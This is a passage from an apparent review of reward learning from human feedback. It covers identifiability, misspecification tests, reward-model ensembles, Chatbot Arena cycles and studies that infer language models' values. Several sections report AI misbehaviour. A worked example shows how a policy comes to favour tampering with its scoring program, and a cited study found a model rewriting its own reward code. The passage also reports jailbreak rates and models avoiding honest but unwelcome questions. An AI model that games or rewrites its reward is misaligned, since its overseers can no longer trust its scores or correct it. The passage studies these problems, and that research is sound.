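They split an explanation of behaviour into a reward function and a planner, which is a rule that turns reward functions into behaviour. Any reward function fits any behaviour if one chooses the right planner, because a planner can ignore the reward and always output what the person does. For the person who takes the treat, possible explanations include:

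| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Does what is best, but discounts by 0.6 | The outcome is worth ten treats |
| Always does what is best | Whatever the person does is good |
| Always does what is worst | Whatever the person does is bad |
| Does what the person does, whatever the reward | Nothing matters |

Simplicity doesn't necessarily favour the first explanation if it is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Every correct explanation contains enough information to generate the person's behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program that does so. Each of the last three explanations consists of that program plus a few fixed instructions, so it is almost as short as possible. The true explanation has to describe the person's values and biases separately and may be longer. Simplicity also can't distinguish a perfectly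 rational person from a perfectly irrational one with the opposite goals, because their descriptions have nearly the same length.

These four explanations can agree about everything the person will ever do, in every situation, so no further behaviour can separate them. Yet they would lead an assistant to do very different things on the person's behalf. Scientists also always have many theories that fit their data, and preferring simple ones may work well for them, but competing scientific theories usually make different predictions about some future observation.

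A better reply is that developers have other information. Skalse and Abate note that the theorem concerns learning both parts at once from a single stream of data. Developers could first learn people's biases from tasks where the goal is known, then use those biases to infer goals in other tasks. Rohin Shah and colleagues tested a two-step approach in 2019 and found it difficult in practice, especially without prior knowledge about the biases. It also requires the biases to carry over from one task to another, which developers can't confirm from the behaviour alone.

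Developers can also assume that people are usually better than chance at getting what they want, which rules out the perfectly irrational planner, or they can assume specific biases taken from psychology. According to Hong and colleagues, Lawrence Chan and colleagues showed in 2021 that a learner that knows which bias a person has can sometimes infer the reward better than it could if the person acted optimally. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem allows such assumptions, but it means that developers have to state them and defend them with something other than the behaviour they are trying to explain.

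### People who are still learning

The standard models also assume that a person's way of acting stays the same while the observer watches. But someone exploring a film service may watch several genres before discovering that they like thrillers. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study what an observer can infer from watching such a person without seeing the rewards they receive.

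The first assumption is only that the person has no regret in the long run, so the average reward they lose by not always choosing the best option shrinks to zero. An observer can then do nearly as well as the person by predicting that the person's last choice is best. If the person faces the same choice each time and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the observer's total loss exceeds the person's by at most 1.

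But the observer can't learn how good the other options are. Someone who watches only thrillers may like every genre equally or dislike everything else, and loses nothing by that choice in either case. The observer sees the same choices both ways, so its error in estimating the full reward function can stay constant however many choices it sees. Such an estimate may be useless if thrillers become unavailable.

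The observer can do better if the person keeps making informative mistakes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider a person who makes Boltzmann choices with a known β, based on estimates of the rewards that gradually become accurate. The observer counts how often the person has chosen each option and sets

R(a) = log(share of choices that went to a) / β + a constant.

If the person's total estimation error over T choices grows no faster than √T, the observer's total error grows only slightly faster, so its average error shrinks towards zero. The early choices that reflected ignorance make up a shrinking share of the data. The guarantee is weaker if the person rarely chooses some options, and it depends on Boltzmann choice being the right model, which the researchers acknowledge doesn't fully capture the limits of human reasoning.

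### People who never become experts

Some people never learn to do the whole task well, but several of them together may show how to do it. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, avoid choosing a detailed behaviour model for these people. Instead, they ask for a limit on how far each person's behaviour falls short of the best possible. If that limit is ε for some person, they keep only reward functions under which

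(highest achievable reward) − (reward of that person's behaviour) ≤ ε.

They do this for each person and keep the reward functions that satisfy every condition. If the limits are correct, adding a person can rule out wrong reward functions but never the true one. The researchers prove that, if the demonstrators cover the task well enough, this can recover the reward functions that make the ideal behaviour optimal, even if nobody comes close to that behaviour. They also construct cases in which their method's error can be made arbitrarily small while the error of maximum-entropy and ranking-based methods stays constant.

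The researchers compared their method with maximum-entropy IRL on a 20 × 20 grid containing 20 portals. In one experiment, each demonstrator knew how to use one portal and ignored the rest. They measured how far the behaviour that was optimal under the true reward fell short of the best possible score under the learned reward, so a score of 0 is ideal.

| Method | 1 demonstrator | 20 demonstrators |
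|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |
| Intersecting the conditions | 0.389 | 0.043 |

Maximum entropy barely improved because it gives high rewards to common behaviour. Nineteen of the 20 demonstrators ignored any given portal, so most of the data was evidence that ignoring it was right.

In a second experiment, the researchers trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on arithmetic problems that required five tools. Each simulated demonstrator could use only one tool correctly. With the researchers' method, the learned model scored a fully correct answer above one with at most one mistake in 70% of cases, compared with 32% for maximum entropy and 50% for a model that scores every answer the same.

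The conditions alone don't select a useful goal, because a reward function that gives everything the same score satisfies all of them. Kim and colleagues choose the reward function that scores the demonstrators furthest above a baseline policy they assume is worse. They also need to know each person's limit. If the limits are unknown, they suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while monitoring performance. Limits that are too tight can exclude the true reward function. The demonstrations alone can't show how far each person falls short, because that depends on the goal the developers are trying to infer.

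## Test whether two methods share a target

Suppose two teams use different methods to train reward models on feedback from the same people, and the models disagree. The disagreement could be noise, or the methods could be converging to different rewards as data grows. To find out which, the teams can change the amount of data and the mix of comparisons, then measure how the disagreement changes.

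### Watch the gap as the sample grows

The teams should first remove harmless differences between the two reward functions by using only the gap in scores between two responses to the same prompt and, if necessary, putting both functions on the same scale.

They then train both methods on random samples of increasing size and measure the gap between the two estimates on a fixed set of test pairs. If both methods have ordinary sampling errors, the average squared gap is about

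Δ² + v/n,

where Δ is the difference between the methods' limits, n is the sample size and v measures the noise. If Δ is zero, the typical gap shrinks like 1/√n, so it halves whenever the sample quadruples. Otherwise it levels off at the size of Δ. A plot of the squared gap against 1/n is roughly a straight line, and its height where 1/n reaches zero estimates Δ².

The two populations from the worked example at the start, which both have an average utility of −0.5, show the difference. Suppose one team averages n ratings and another fits a Bradley-Terry model to n comparisons from other people. Suppose also that ratings in the population where everybody agrees contain random errors with a standard deviation of 2.3, which matches the spread of ratings in the divided population.

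| Ratings and comparisons (n of each) | Typical gap, everybody at −0.5 | Typical gap, 70% at +1 and 30% at −4 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.31 | 0.65 |
| 400 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| 1,600 | 0.08 | 0.57 |
| 6,400 | 0.04 | 0.57 |

"Typical" here means the square root of the average squared gap. A gap of 0.4 at n = 100 would be unremarkable in either population, so the trend is more informative than any one gap.

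As the samples grow, they need to include more annotators as well as more labels. If each team keeps using its own 50 annotators, the gap can level off merely because the two groups want different things. The samples should also overlap as little as possible, since two samples that share most of their labels will give similar results however noisy the labels are.

Two methods can have the same limit even if the gap between them shrinks more slowly than 1/√n. The proven error bound for the sign estimator shrinks only like n^(−1/3), and large neural networks may follow neither rate. A gap that stays flat while the sample doubles several times is stronger evidence that the limits differ.

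### Hausman's test

A gap at one sample size can still be informative if one knows how large a gap chance would produce. Hausman (1978), in *Specification Tests in Econometrics*, worked this out for a particular pair of estimators. One, b₀, is the most precise available if the model is right but may converge to something else if the model is wrong. The other, b₁, is less precise but converges to the intended quantity either way. With q = b₁ − b₀, the test statistic is

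m = q′ V(q)⁻¹ q, where V(q) = V(b₁) − V(b₀).

V stands for variance, or for a matrix of variances and covariances if q contains several numbers. If q is a single number, m is q²/V(q). If the model is right and the sample is large, m follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom for each number in q. For a single number, m then exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time.

The formula for V(q) has no covariance term, even though two estimates from the same data are usually correlated. Hausman shows that this is because b₀ and q are uncorrelated when the model is right. If they were correlated, adding a small multiple of q to b₀ would cancel some of b₀'s error without introducing bias, since q averages zero. The result would be more precise than b₀, which is impossible because b₀ is already the most precise estimator. Since b₁ = b₀ + q and the two terms are uncorrelated, V(b₁) = V(b₀)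 + V(q).

Xing's three-option example can serve as a test case. A beats B 60% of the time, A beats C 60% of the time and B beats C 88% of the time. Suppose developers observe exactly these rates in 100 comparisons of each pair and want to estimate the log odds of A beating B. The estimate from a Bradley-Terry model fitted to all 300 comparisons is b₀, and the estimate from only the 100 direct comparisons of A with B is b₁. Both variances below use the fitted model's probabilities.

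| Quantity | Value | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| b₁, direct comparisons only | +0.405 | 0.04013 |
| b₀, Bradley-Terry fit to all pairs | −0.116 | 0.02897 |
| q = b₁ − b₀ | 0.521 | 0.01116 |

The statistic m is 0.521²/0.01116, or about 24, a value that chance would very rarely produce. With the same win rates but only 10 comparisons per pair, m would be about 2.4, and the test would miss the problem. Hausman therefore advises looking at the standard error of the difference as well as the test result. A small difference is reassuring only if its standard error is also small, because a large standard error means that the test had little power.

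Many comparisons of reward-learning methods don't fit this setup, because neither method is the most precise one available. The variance is then

V(q) = V(b₁) + V(b₂) − 2·Cov(b₁, b₂),

as the software documentation from Estima explains. If different people supply the ratings and the comparisons, the covariance is zero. In the 70/30 population, 100 of each would give m of about 3.5 on average rates, just short of the threshold, and 400 of each would give about 14. If the same people supply both, developers can resample people with replacement, refit both methods each time and use the variance of the difference. According to the encyclopedia article *Hausman Tests*, White extended the approach to cases where neither estimator is efficient and neither need be consistent when the model is wrong.

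*Specification Tests for the Multinomial Logit Model* (Hausman and McFadden, 1984) applies the same idea to choices from longer lists. The test removes an option and checks whether the estimates change. They should stay the same if independence of irrelevant alternatives holds. In the example with "dog", "cat" and "feline", removing "feline" changes the log odds of "dog" over "cat" from log 2, or 0.69, to 0.

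A rejection doesn't show which estimate to use. Buja, Berk and colleagues (2016), in *Models as Approximations — Part II*, point out that the mean and the median are the same number in a normal distribution but different quantities in general. That difference doesn't make the median a biased version of the mean. Similarly, a significant gap between the average rating and a Bradley-Terry score shows that they measure different things, and developers still have to decide which one they want.

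### Change the comparison weights

Developers can often test a single method against itself by giving each comparison a new weight in the loss and refitting, without new labels. A misspecified Bradley-Terry fit depends on how often each response appears in the data, as *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also proves, so reweighting can change the fit. If the model is right, reweighting should change only the sampling noise.

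In the three-option example, equal weights put B ahead of A by 0.12. Giving the A–B pair 80% of the weight puts A ahead by 0.32. The direct estimate in the Hausman test, 0.405, comes from giving that pair all the weight.

The new weights should reflect choices that developers might defend, such as weighting by expected use instead of equally. Developers should choose them before seeing the results, because trying enough weights will eventually produce a striking change by chance. Giving some annotators more weight than others is different because it changes whose preferences count, so the fitted reward could change even if every person followed the Bradley-Terry model perfectly.

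### Why error bars and ensembles miss the problem

The usual measures of uncertainty apply to one method at a time. A confidence interval, even with the sandwich correction, measures only how far an estimate may be from the value that method would approach with unlimited data. *On the So-Called “Huber Sandwich Estimator” and “Robust Standard Errors”* (2012) notes that this correction is unlikely to help much if the model is nearly correct. A bootstrap, which refits the method to resampled data, has the same limitation unless developers apply it to the difference between two methods' estimates.

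An ensemble is a group of reward models whose scores developers combine. Its members usually have the same data and loss function and differ only in their random seeds. In the 70/30 population, 25 Bradley-Terry models would all converge to +0.069, and their agreement would make that value look reliable.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested ensembles on two summarisation tasks and one dialogue task. They pretrained five versions of a language model that differed only in their random seed, then fine-tuned each five times, which produced 25 reward models for each task and model size. The models had nearly the same accuracy on held-out data from the training distribution, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. But when two models with different pretraining seeds scored the same 16 responses, their top-scoring responses differed more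 than half the time on the dialogue task and on one of the summarisation tasks. Reinforcement learning increased the disagreement.

Combining reward models improved the choice of summaries. When the largest reward models each picked the best of several Reddit summaries, an average single model's choice beat the starting policy's summary 85.3% of the time. An ensemble that varied only the fine-tuning seed won 87.3% of the time, and one that varied the pretraining seed won 90%. An even larger reward model trained on the same preferences judged the comparisons, so it may have shared some of the errors.

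No ensemble caught errors that all its members shared. In the dialogue data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses contained lists. After training against the ensemble, about half of the policy's responses did. Reddit summaries doubled in length, and policies trained for factual accuracy learned to leave out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training moves the policy to responses unlike any in the data, where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way. Disagreement within an ensemble can therefore show that the data don't determine a score, but agreement is weak evidence that the score is right.

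### Reward models that disagree despite sharing data

The choice of starting model can have a more systematic effect than the seed. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) used ten leading reward models, built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma language models, to score every possible one-token answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Compared with each other, Llama-based models favoured words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", while Gemma-based models favoured words about relationships, such as "love" and "family". The original language models showed the same difference before preference training.

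To rule out differences in the preference data, the researchers trained their own reward models with the same data and settings, changing only the starting model. On a dataset of about 77,000 preferences, the gap between Llama and Gemma narrowed early in training and then stayed roughly constant. On another dataset, they varied the number of preferences from 13,000 to 106,000, similar to the sample-growth check described above. More data narrowed the gap, and roughly 100,000 preferences were enough to remove most of it.

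That pattern suggests too little data rather than different limits. But reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both Llama-based and Gemma-based ones after training on 100,000 preferences. A pair of models from another research group still differed widely after more than 630,000, but their training method deliberately preserved some of the original language model's abilities and may have preserved its preferences too.

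*RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models tend to rank responses from their own base model higher than other reward models do, even when the models are separated by training data.

None of this shows that the Bradley-Terry model is wrong. Changing the seed doesn't change the assumptions, the loss function or the set of available reward functions, so if there is a unique limit, it is the same for both seeds. Two seeds can still produce different reward models because the data are limited, training stops early or several reward functions fit equally well. The last explanation is especially plausible for questions that ask for the greatest thing ever in one word, which may hardly appear in the preference data. The answer then depends on the starting model, and adding more comparisons of cooking advice or computer code might never change that.

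The effect of changing the base model is harder to interpret, because two architectures may be able to express different reward functions. If neither can express the true one, they could converge to different reward functions even with unlimited data. Developers could investigate by collecting comparisons on the disputed questions, such as between answers about freedom and answers about love. If the gap between the models then closes, that would suggest missing data caused it. If the gap persists, and the models also make different, stable errors in predicting those choices, a better explanation is that the models are limited in which reward functions they can express.

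### Testing for cycles in Chatbot Arena

The Chatbot Arena analysis described earlier tests whether a whole set of comparisons is consistent with a single set of scores. Of 57,477 votes, Xing kept 15,001, covering 74 pairs among 32 chatbots. A Bradley-Terry model has 31 free scores for 32 chatbots, so these pairs form 74 − 31 = 43 independent loops that could be inconsistent.

Cyclic inconsistency accounted for 4.2% of the variation in the log odds, against 2.5% expected from noise alone (p = 0.008). A likelihood-ratio test, which compares how probable the votes are with and without the Bradley-Terry restriction, gave nearly the same result. Its statistic was 70.6, against about 43 expected from noise alone (p = 0.007).

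The result depends somewhat on how one prepares the data. It holds with a minimum of 50 votes per pair (p = 0.046) or 200 (p = 0.008). Counting each tie as half a win for both sides weakens it to p = 0.06, and it disappears if the analysis also includes pairs with few votes. No single loop of three chatbots is significant after correcting for the number of loops examined, so the evidence comes from many small inconsistencies.

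In Xing's model, cycles come from differences in how much attention people pay to different comparisons. But the votes are also pooled across people and prompts, which can create cycles even if every voter is attentive and consistent. Suppose three equally large groups value A, B and C at (2, 1, 0), (0, 2, 1) and (1, 0, 2), and each person follows the Bradley-Terry model. A then beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 52.7% of the time. The log odds around the loop sum to about 0.33, although they sum to zero within each group.

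Xing acknowledges this explanation. Repeating the test within groups of similar voters or prompts could help distinguish the two explanations, but it would need much more data. With all the votes, the likelihood-ratio statistic exceeds its expected value by about 28. With a quarter of them, the same inconsistency would add only about 7, which is less than the statistic's chance variation of about 9.

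Andrews, Chen and Tecchio (2025) give another reason to report such statistics in an econometrics paper, *The purpose of an estimator is what it does*. They study models with more observed quantities than free parameters, and measure overall misfit with the J-statistic, which in large samples is close to the likelihood-ratio statistic here. If the misfit is about as large as the sampling noise, a researcher who can weight the data freely can produce a t-statistic of at least √J against any hypothesis. For Chatbot Arena, √70.6 is about 8.4, far above the usual threshold of 2. Some of those weightings would correspond to no sensible way of collecting votes, and √J would be about 6.6 even without any misspecification. Still, an analyst can greatly influence the result when the weights aren't fixed in advance. Andrews, Chen and Tecchio reviewed 22 recent economics papers that use such models,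 and only 3 reported a formal test of the misfit.

### Whether a small misfit matters

The misfit in the Arena scores, 0.0034 bits per comparison or about 0.0013 after correcting for noise, is negligible for predicting the next vote. It could matter more when developers train a policy against the scores, because training can amplify small errors and push the policy toward rare ones.

Xing's three-option example shows the amplification. When ε is small, the best-fitting scores lose about ε²/2 bits per comparison, so a loss of 0.0013 bits corresponds to ε of about 0.05. A then beats B 51.3% of the time, but the fitted scores put B ahead by 0.034. With a penalty strength of τ = 0.1, training on these scores multiplies the odds of B against A by 1.4, whereas training on the direct log odds would multiply the odds of A against B by about 1.7. With τ = 0.01, the factors are about 30 for B and 160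 for A, so a tiny fitting error reverses a strong tendency in the policy.

The reversal does almost no harm if A and B really are almost equally good, but it could do a great deal of harm if people split nearly evenly because they overlooked a serious flaw in B. The size of the misfit doesn't distinguish these cases.

An average can also hide large errors in a few places. Suppose people prefer one kind of response 90% of the time but the fitted model predicts 10%. That error loses about 2.5 bits per comparison, but if it affected only one comparison in 2,000, the average loss would be just 0.0013 bits. A policy that can produce such responses may do so far more often than they appear in the data. The spread of lists in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiment shows that training can amplify a rare feature this way, though they did not trace the spread to cycles.

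The Arena result doesn't show how large this danger is in practice, because its scores rank whole chatbots. Developers can instead check the fit on responses that the trained policy produces, and collect new human comparisons of those responses before relying on the reward.

### Looking for hidden disagreement

Another test asks whether a single score per response leaves out something that influenced people's choices. In 2023, Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning, which gives each response a range of possible scores. In one version, response a has a normal distribution with mean μ(a) and standard deviation s(a), and the model predicts

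P(a preferred to b) = Φ( (μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(s(a)² + s(b)²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, another S-shaped curve. The spread is meant to represent differences between people, criteria or circumstances, so it need not disappear with unlimited data. The researchers summarise it as

r² = (variance of μ) / (variance of μ + average of s²).

An r² near 1 means the responses explain most of the variation in scores. A low value suggests that something missing from the model's inputs affects the choices.

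They tested the method on HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic in which some annotators chose the more helpful response and others chose the less harmful one. When a model is trained on both parts, its input doesn't include which criterion applied to each comparison. They also trained ordinary reward models and tested them on jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The jailbreak rate below is the share of these prompts for which the reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one.

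| Training data | r² of the distributional model | Jailbreak rate, ordinary model | Accuracy on helpfulness, ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.89 | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 0.77 | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 0.53 | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The drop in r² to 0.53 shows that the method detected the mixture without information about which criterion each label used. A second version, which divides the scores into categories, gave lower values for all three datasets: 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. The harmlessness data alone scored 0.53 in this version, the same as the mixed data in the first. Because no fixed threshold separates clean data from mixed data, developers should compare r² only between datasets analysed in the same way.

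The extra information also helped reduce jailbreaks. Scoring each response by the bottom 1% of its distribution lowered the category version's jailbreak rate from 32.1% to 13.4% without changing its accuracy on helpfulness. The normal version's jailbreak rate fell from 30.5% to 20.3%, but its accuracy on helpfulness also fell, from 68.4% to 66.4%. Without this cautious scoring, both versions did worse on jailbreaks than the ordinary model. The experiment tested how the reward models ranked prepared answers and did not use the models to train chatbots.

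A wide distribution could reflect several groups of people, different instructions or one person's inconsistency, and its width doesn't show which. A 60% win rate fits a score gap of 0.25 with a combined spread of 1 just as well as a gap of 2.5 with a spread of 10, so choosing between them requires other comparisons and an assumed shape for the distribution. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review, cites a result that pairwise choices alone cannot identify hidden types of annotators and that rankings of at least three responses are necessary. As described earlier, several comparisons linked to the same person can also help under further assumptions.

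Later work has developed the idea. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) also treats reward as a probability distribution and shows that the Bradley-Terry model is a special case. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (2025) looks for several components of preference instead of one score.

*PEBS* (Raj, 2026) uses annotators' identities to adjust for how each person uses a rating scale. The method multiplies the shared reward by a personal factor and adds a personal constant, pulling both towards the population average when a person has given few ratings. On PRISM, it reduced the typical error in predicting 1,394 people's ratings from 25.5 to 23.3 points on a 100-point scale. Some of that improvement remained when Raj shuffled the reward scores, so part of it came from learning who gives high ratings.

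The share of pairs ranked correctly stayed at 68.34%. Raj proves that this share cannot change when every personal factor is positive, because scaling a person's scores by a positive factor or shifting them never changes which of two responses scores higher. A benchmark that reports only this share therefore cannot detect errors in the size of rewards, even though those errors affect how strongly training pushes the policy.

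### What no comparison of methods can detect

Andrews and colleagues distinguish whether a model fits the distribution of the data from whether it correctly connects the data to the quantity of interest. The tests above can directly check only the fit, so a model may pass them all and still connect the data to that quantity incorrectly.

Two methods can share the wrong target. In the 70/30 population, a Bradley-Terry fit, unrestricted DPO, the sign estimator and Nash learning from human feedback all rank the new option higher, although the default has higher average utility. Two options form only one pair, so there are no loops to check and reweighting pairs changes nothing. Honest, comparable ratings would reveal the difference from average utility, but training more methods on the same comparisons would not.

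Even a different kind of feedback can repeat the same mistake. In the software installation example, ratings would favour the hidden failure just as comparisons do, because both depend on the same misleading log. As the sample grows, the two estimates could agree more closely while both favour the worse outcome.

Other values cannot be detected in the data at all. As described earlier, two populations whose average utilities have opposite signs can produce identical anonymous comparisons, so even a perfect match between methods that use only those comparisons is no evidence about which population produced them. Telling the populations apart requires evidence that differs between them, such as ratings with a common zero point, just as detecting the hidden installation failure requires inspecting the computer itself.

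## State what the system has learned to value

Developers who fit a reward model and train a policy on it often conclude that the system has learned what people want. This can mean four different things, and evidence for one may do little to support the others.

### Four separate claims

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The fitted reward function predicts people's answers | Accurate predictions for new people and new prompts |
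| It equals a named target, such as average utility | Data that would look different if it equalled something else |
| The trained policy pursues that reward | Behaviour in situations where pursuing the reward and following some other rule would lead to different actions |
| The system holds the reward as a value | The same priorities across tasks and contexts, including tasks unlike those in training |

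A system holds a value, in this sense, if it has a stable tendency to favour some outcomes and to act to bring them about. This does not require consciousness.

The first claim can be true while all the others are false. In the 70/30 population, the Bradley-Terry fit predicts the new option's win rate perfectly but gets the sign of its average utility wrong. Predicting people's answers well also doesn't show what a policy does after training. The second and third claims are also independent, since a policy can closely follow a reward that misses its target.

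The claims also belong to different research traditions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) contrasts economists, who mostly try to infer the objective behind the data they observe, with control researchers, who take the objective as given and look for a policy that achieves it. The second claim falls under the economists' task and the third under the control researchers'. Reward learning involves both tasks, so a developer can do one well and still fail at the other.

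The fourth claim is about the trained system, which is separate from the reward model. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) warn in *Utility Engineering* against confusing a reward model with a language model's own values, even though the reward model guided its training.

### Making a loose claim precise

"The model learned human preferences" leaves out nearly everything that earlier sections found to matter. A precise version might be:

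"For each test prompt, the reward model ranks four candidate answers by their Borda score among adults who used the service in March. We trained it with a cross-entropy loss on one comparison from each of 10,000 randomly chosen users. We showed all six pairs of answers equally often and assumed that choices follow the Bradley-Terry model with one reward function for everybody."

This statement specifies the people (adult users in March), the target (the Borda score), the feedback (one comparison each), the behaviour model, the comparison weights and the loss. Other researchers can check it by having a new sample of users compare the same answers, computing the Borda scores directly and seeing whether the rankings match.

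The ranking requires equal comparison weights and a sufficiently flexible reward model, but it does not require the Bradley-Terry assumption to be true. These anonymous comparisons are not enough to support a claim about average utility.

The precise version does not describe the chatbot trained on these scores. A claim about the chatbot would need its own evidence, such as how often it gives the highest-ranked answer to new prompts.

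### Why a policy may not pursue its reward

Some reasons are mundane. Training may stop early, the penalty may keep the policy near the reference policy, or the policy may be unable to express the best behaviour. A deeper problem is that several rules can earn the same reward throughout training but diverge afterwards.

In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this with CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through a level to reach a coin. They trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far end. When they moved the coin, the agents often ran past it to the end. The reward for reaching the coin was correct, and the agents could still run and jump well. But "get the coin" and "go to the end" had earned the same reward in training, so the reward could not determine which rule the agents learned. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. It resembles the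 identifiability problem in reward learning, except that the ambiguity is between the reward and the policy.

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, made a broader argument the same year in his essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. Many reinforcement learning algorithms use reward to determine how to change a network, but the network need not represent the reward or try to increase it. What it learns depends on which actions it happened to take and how training reinforced them.

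A small calculation illustrates the point. Suppose a policy gives each action a score z(a) and chooses actions with probability π(a) proportional to e^z(a). A standard policy-gradient method changes each score, on average, in proportion to

π(a) · (R(a) − average reward).

Suppose the policy gives a good answer, worth 1, and a bad answer, worth 0, half the time each. It also has a one-in-a-billion chance of tampering with the scoring program, which would earn a reward of 1,000. The average change is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for the good answer and about 0.000001 for tampering. A planner that knew about the 1,000 would tamper immediately, but this policy will almost certainly learn to give good answers and never discover the reward for tampering.

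One reply to Turner is that this protection disappears once the policy finds the exploit. If it tampers 1% of the time, the average change for tampering is about 9.9, so training strongly favours it. Another reply is that some systems do choose actions by their predicted reward. A chatbot that writes 16 answers and returns the one its reward model scores highest is optimizing that score. Training on many different tasks might also favour a network that works out how each task is scored, because that strategy succeeds on all of them. Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2024 that a language model trained on a series of tasks it could game sometimes rewrote its own reward code, which it had not been trained to do. Turner's argument shows that a policy need not pursue reward, but doesn't rule out policies that do.

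More recently, in *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 language models choices between tasks and made them start on the one they chose. Given a shorter and a longer version of a task, the models chose the shorter one more often for tedious tasks, such as sorting words, than for creative tasks of the same length. They strongly avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. The estimated effect corresponds to choosing such a question over an otherwise similar one only about 14% of the time. Nearly every model's favourite questions were ones designed to show what models write when they can write anything.

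Wang and colleagues argue that training objectives don't easily explain many of these preferences, since developers often reward models for doing tedious work. The evidence is suggestive, but they did not have the models from before preference training, so they could not tell which training stage produced each preference. Developers also don't publish every reward they use.

### Inferring a system's values from its choices

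If the reward function doesn't determine what a system values, researchers can study the system's choices instead. They then face the problems of reward learning again, this time in inferring the values of an AI system instead of a person.

Mazeika and colleagues had 23 language models choose which of two outcomes they preferred, with pairs drawn from 500 outcomes such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. The researchers fitted a utility to each outcome with the normal-distribution model described earlier. The fit improved with model size, and preference cycles became rarer, falling below 1% of sampled triples for the largest models. In open-ended questions, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. The researchers could also predict the utilities from the models' internal activations. They concluded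 that coherent value systems emerge as models grow.

The most striking results were exchange rates. For N units of a good X, such as lives saved in some country, they fitted

U_X(N) = a_X · ln(N) + b_X

and calculated how much of one good has the same utility as a given amount of another. By this method, GPT-4o valued one life in Japan about as much as ten in the United States.

A low rate of cycles is weaker evidence of coherence than it seems, because the rate depends on which outcomes the researchers compare. Suppose a model chooses x over y and y over z 95% of the time each, and x over z 99.9% of the time. If its answers to the three pairs are independent, they form a cycle about 0.3% of the time. If the options are closer together, with probabilities of 60%, 60% and 70%, they form a cycle 22% of the time. Both sets of choices can come from a consistent ranking with some noise. A model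 that answers more decisively will therefore have fewer cycles even if its ranking is no more consistent.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, object that a utility function is easy to fit to a fixed list of choices. They test models by making one option better or worse. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. They took 100 of the outcomes from *Utility Engineering*, wrote seven versions of each from worst to best, and compared every version with 30 other outcomes. A set of seven passed if the win rate never fell as the outcome improved.

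| Model | Sets that passed, without reasoning | Sets that passed, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Giving models time to reason helped more than making them larger, and the medium-sized model was the most coherent. The coherence test is demanding because one small dip among seven win rates counts as a failure. It can also be too lenient, since a model that rejected all seven versions every time would pass.

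Wang and colleagues, by contrast, found fewer cycles in more capable models when choosing between questions to answer. For work tasks, the trend was weak and no longer significant once they excluded models that strongly favoured either the first or the second option. These findings may be compatible, because a model can rank distant outcomes consistently and still respond erratically to a small improvement in one of them. A person, for example, might reliably prefer a holiday to a parking fine but not always prefer eight days of holiday to seven.

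### How the inferred values change with the method

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, kept the fitting method the same and changed the task around each question. Five models faced the same kinds of choices, either with no context or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad order of the outcomes stayed the same, but many rankings within a category changed, and exchange rates changed by a median factor of 2.47.

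A change of that size would turn a rate of ten lives to one into about 4 to 1 or 25 to 1. Exchange rates are this sensitive because they depend exponentially on the fitted utilities. If two goods have the same slope a, a shift of d in the gap between their intercepts multiplies the exchange rate by e^(d/a). With a = 0.5, a shift of 0.45 multiplies the rate by about 2.47. If the two options have a combined spread of 1, the same shift would raise the probability of choosing one of them from 50% to only 67%.

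In rankings of countries, all five models leaned more towards richer countries when the question had no context than they did on average across contexts. When the task was writing a video script, they leaned more towards poorer countries than that average. An audit that uses only questions without context would therefore report a systematically different bias from one that uses realistic tasks.

The values a model appears to hold also depend on which answers it is allowed to give. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov et al., 2026) compared how 24 models ranked 16 values in the abstract with the rankings implied by their choices in concrete dilemmas. For one large Llama model, the correlation between the two rankings rose from about 0.2 to 0.7 when the abstract questions allowed it to answer "equal preference" or "depends". When the dilemmas allowed these answers too, the correlation fell to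 near zero or below for many models. The study dropped neutral answers before computing the rankings, and so many answers to the dilemmas were neutral that those rankings rested on the few choices that remained.

The answer to a single question can depend just as much on its wording. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) revisits a finding that OpenAI's reasoning models are more utilitarian than its other models. In the trolley dilemma, which asks whether to sacrifice one person to save several, GPT-4o gave the utilitarian answer 99% to 100% of the time after the author reworded the prompt. With the new wording, all four models tested gave mostly the same answer, so the apparent difference in values came from the original wording.

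### Stated values, choices and effort

A model's description of its own values can differ from what its choices imply. *Utility Engineering* relies mainly on stated preferences, meaning that the models name an outcome but nothing happens as a result. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) compares general principles with decisions in detailed scenarios. Wang and colleagues point out that those decisions are hypothetical too, so they required models to do the task they chose.

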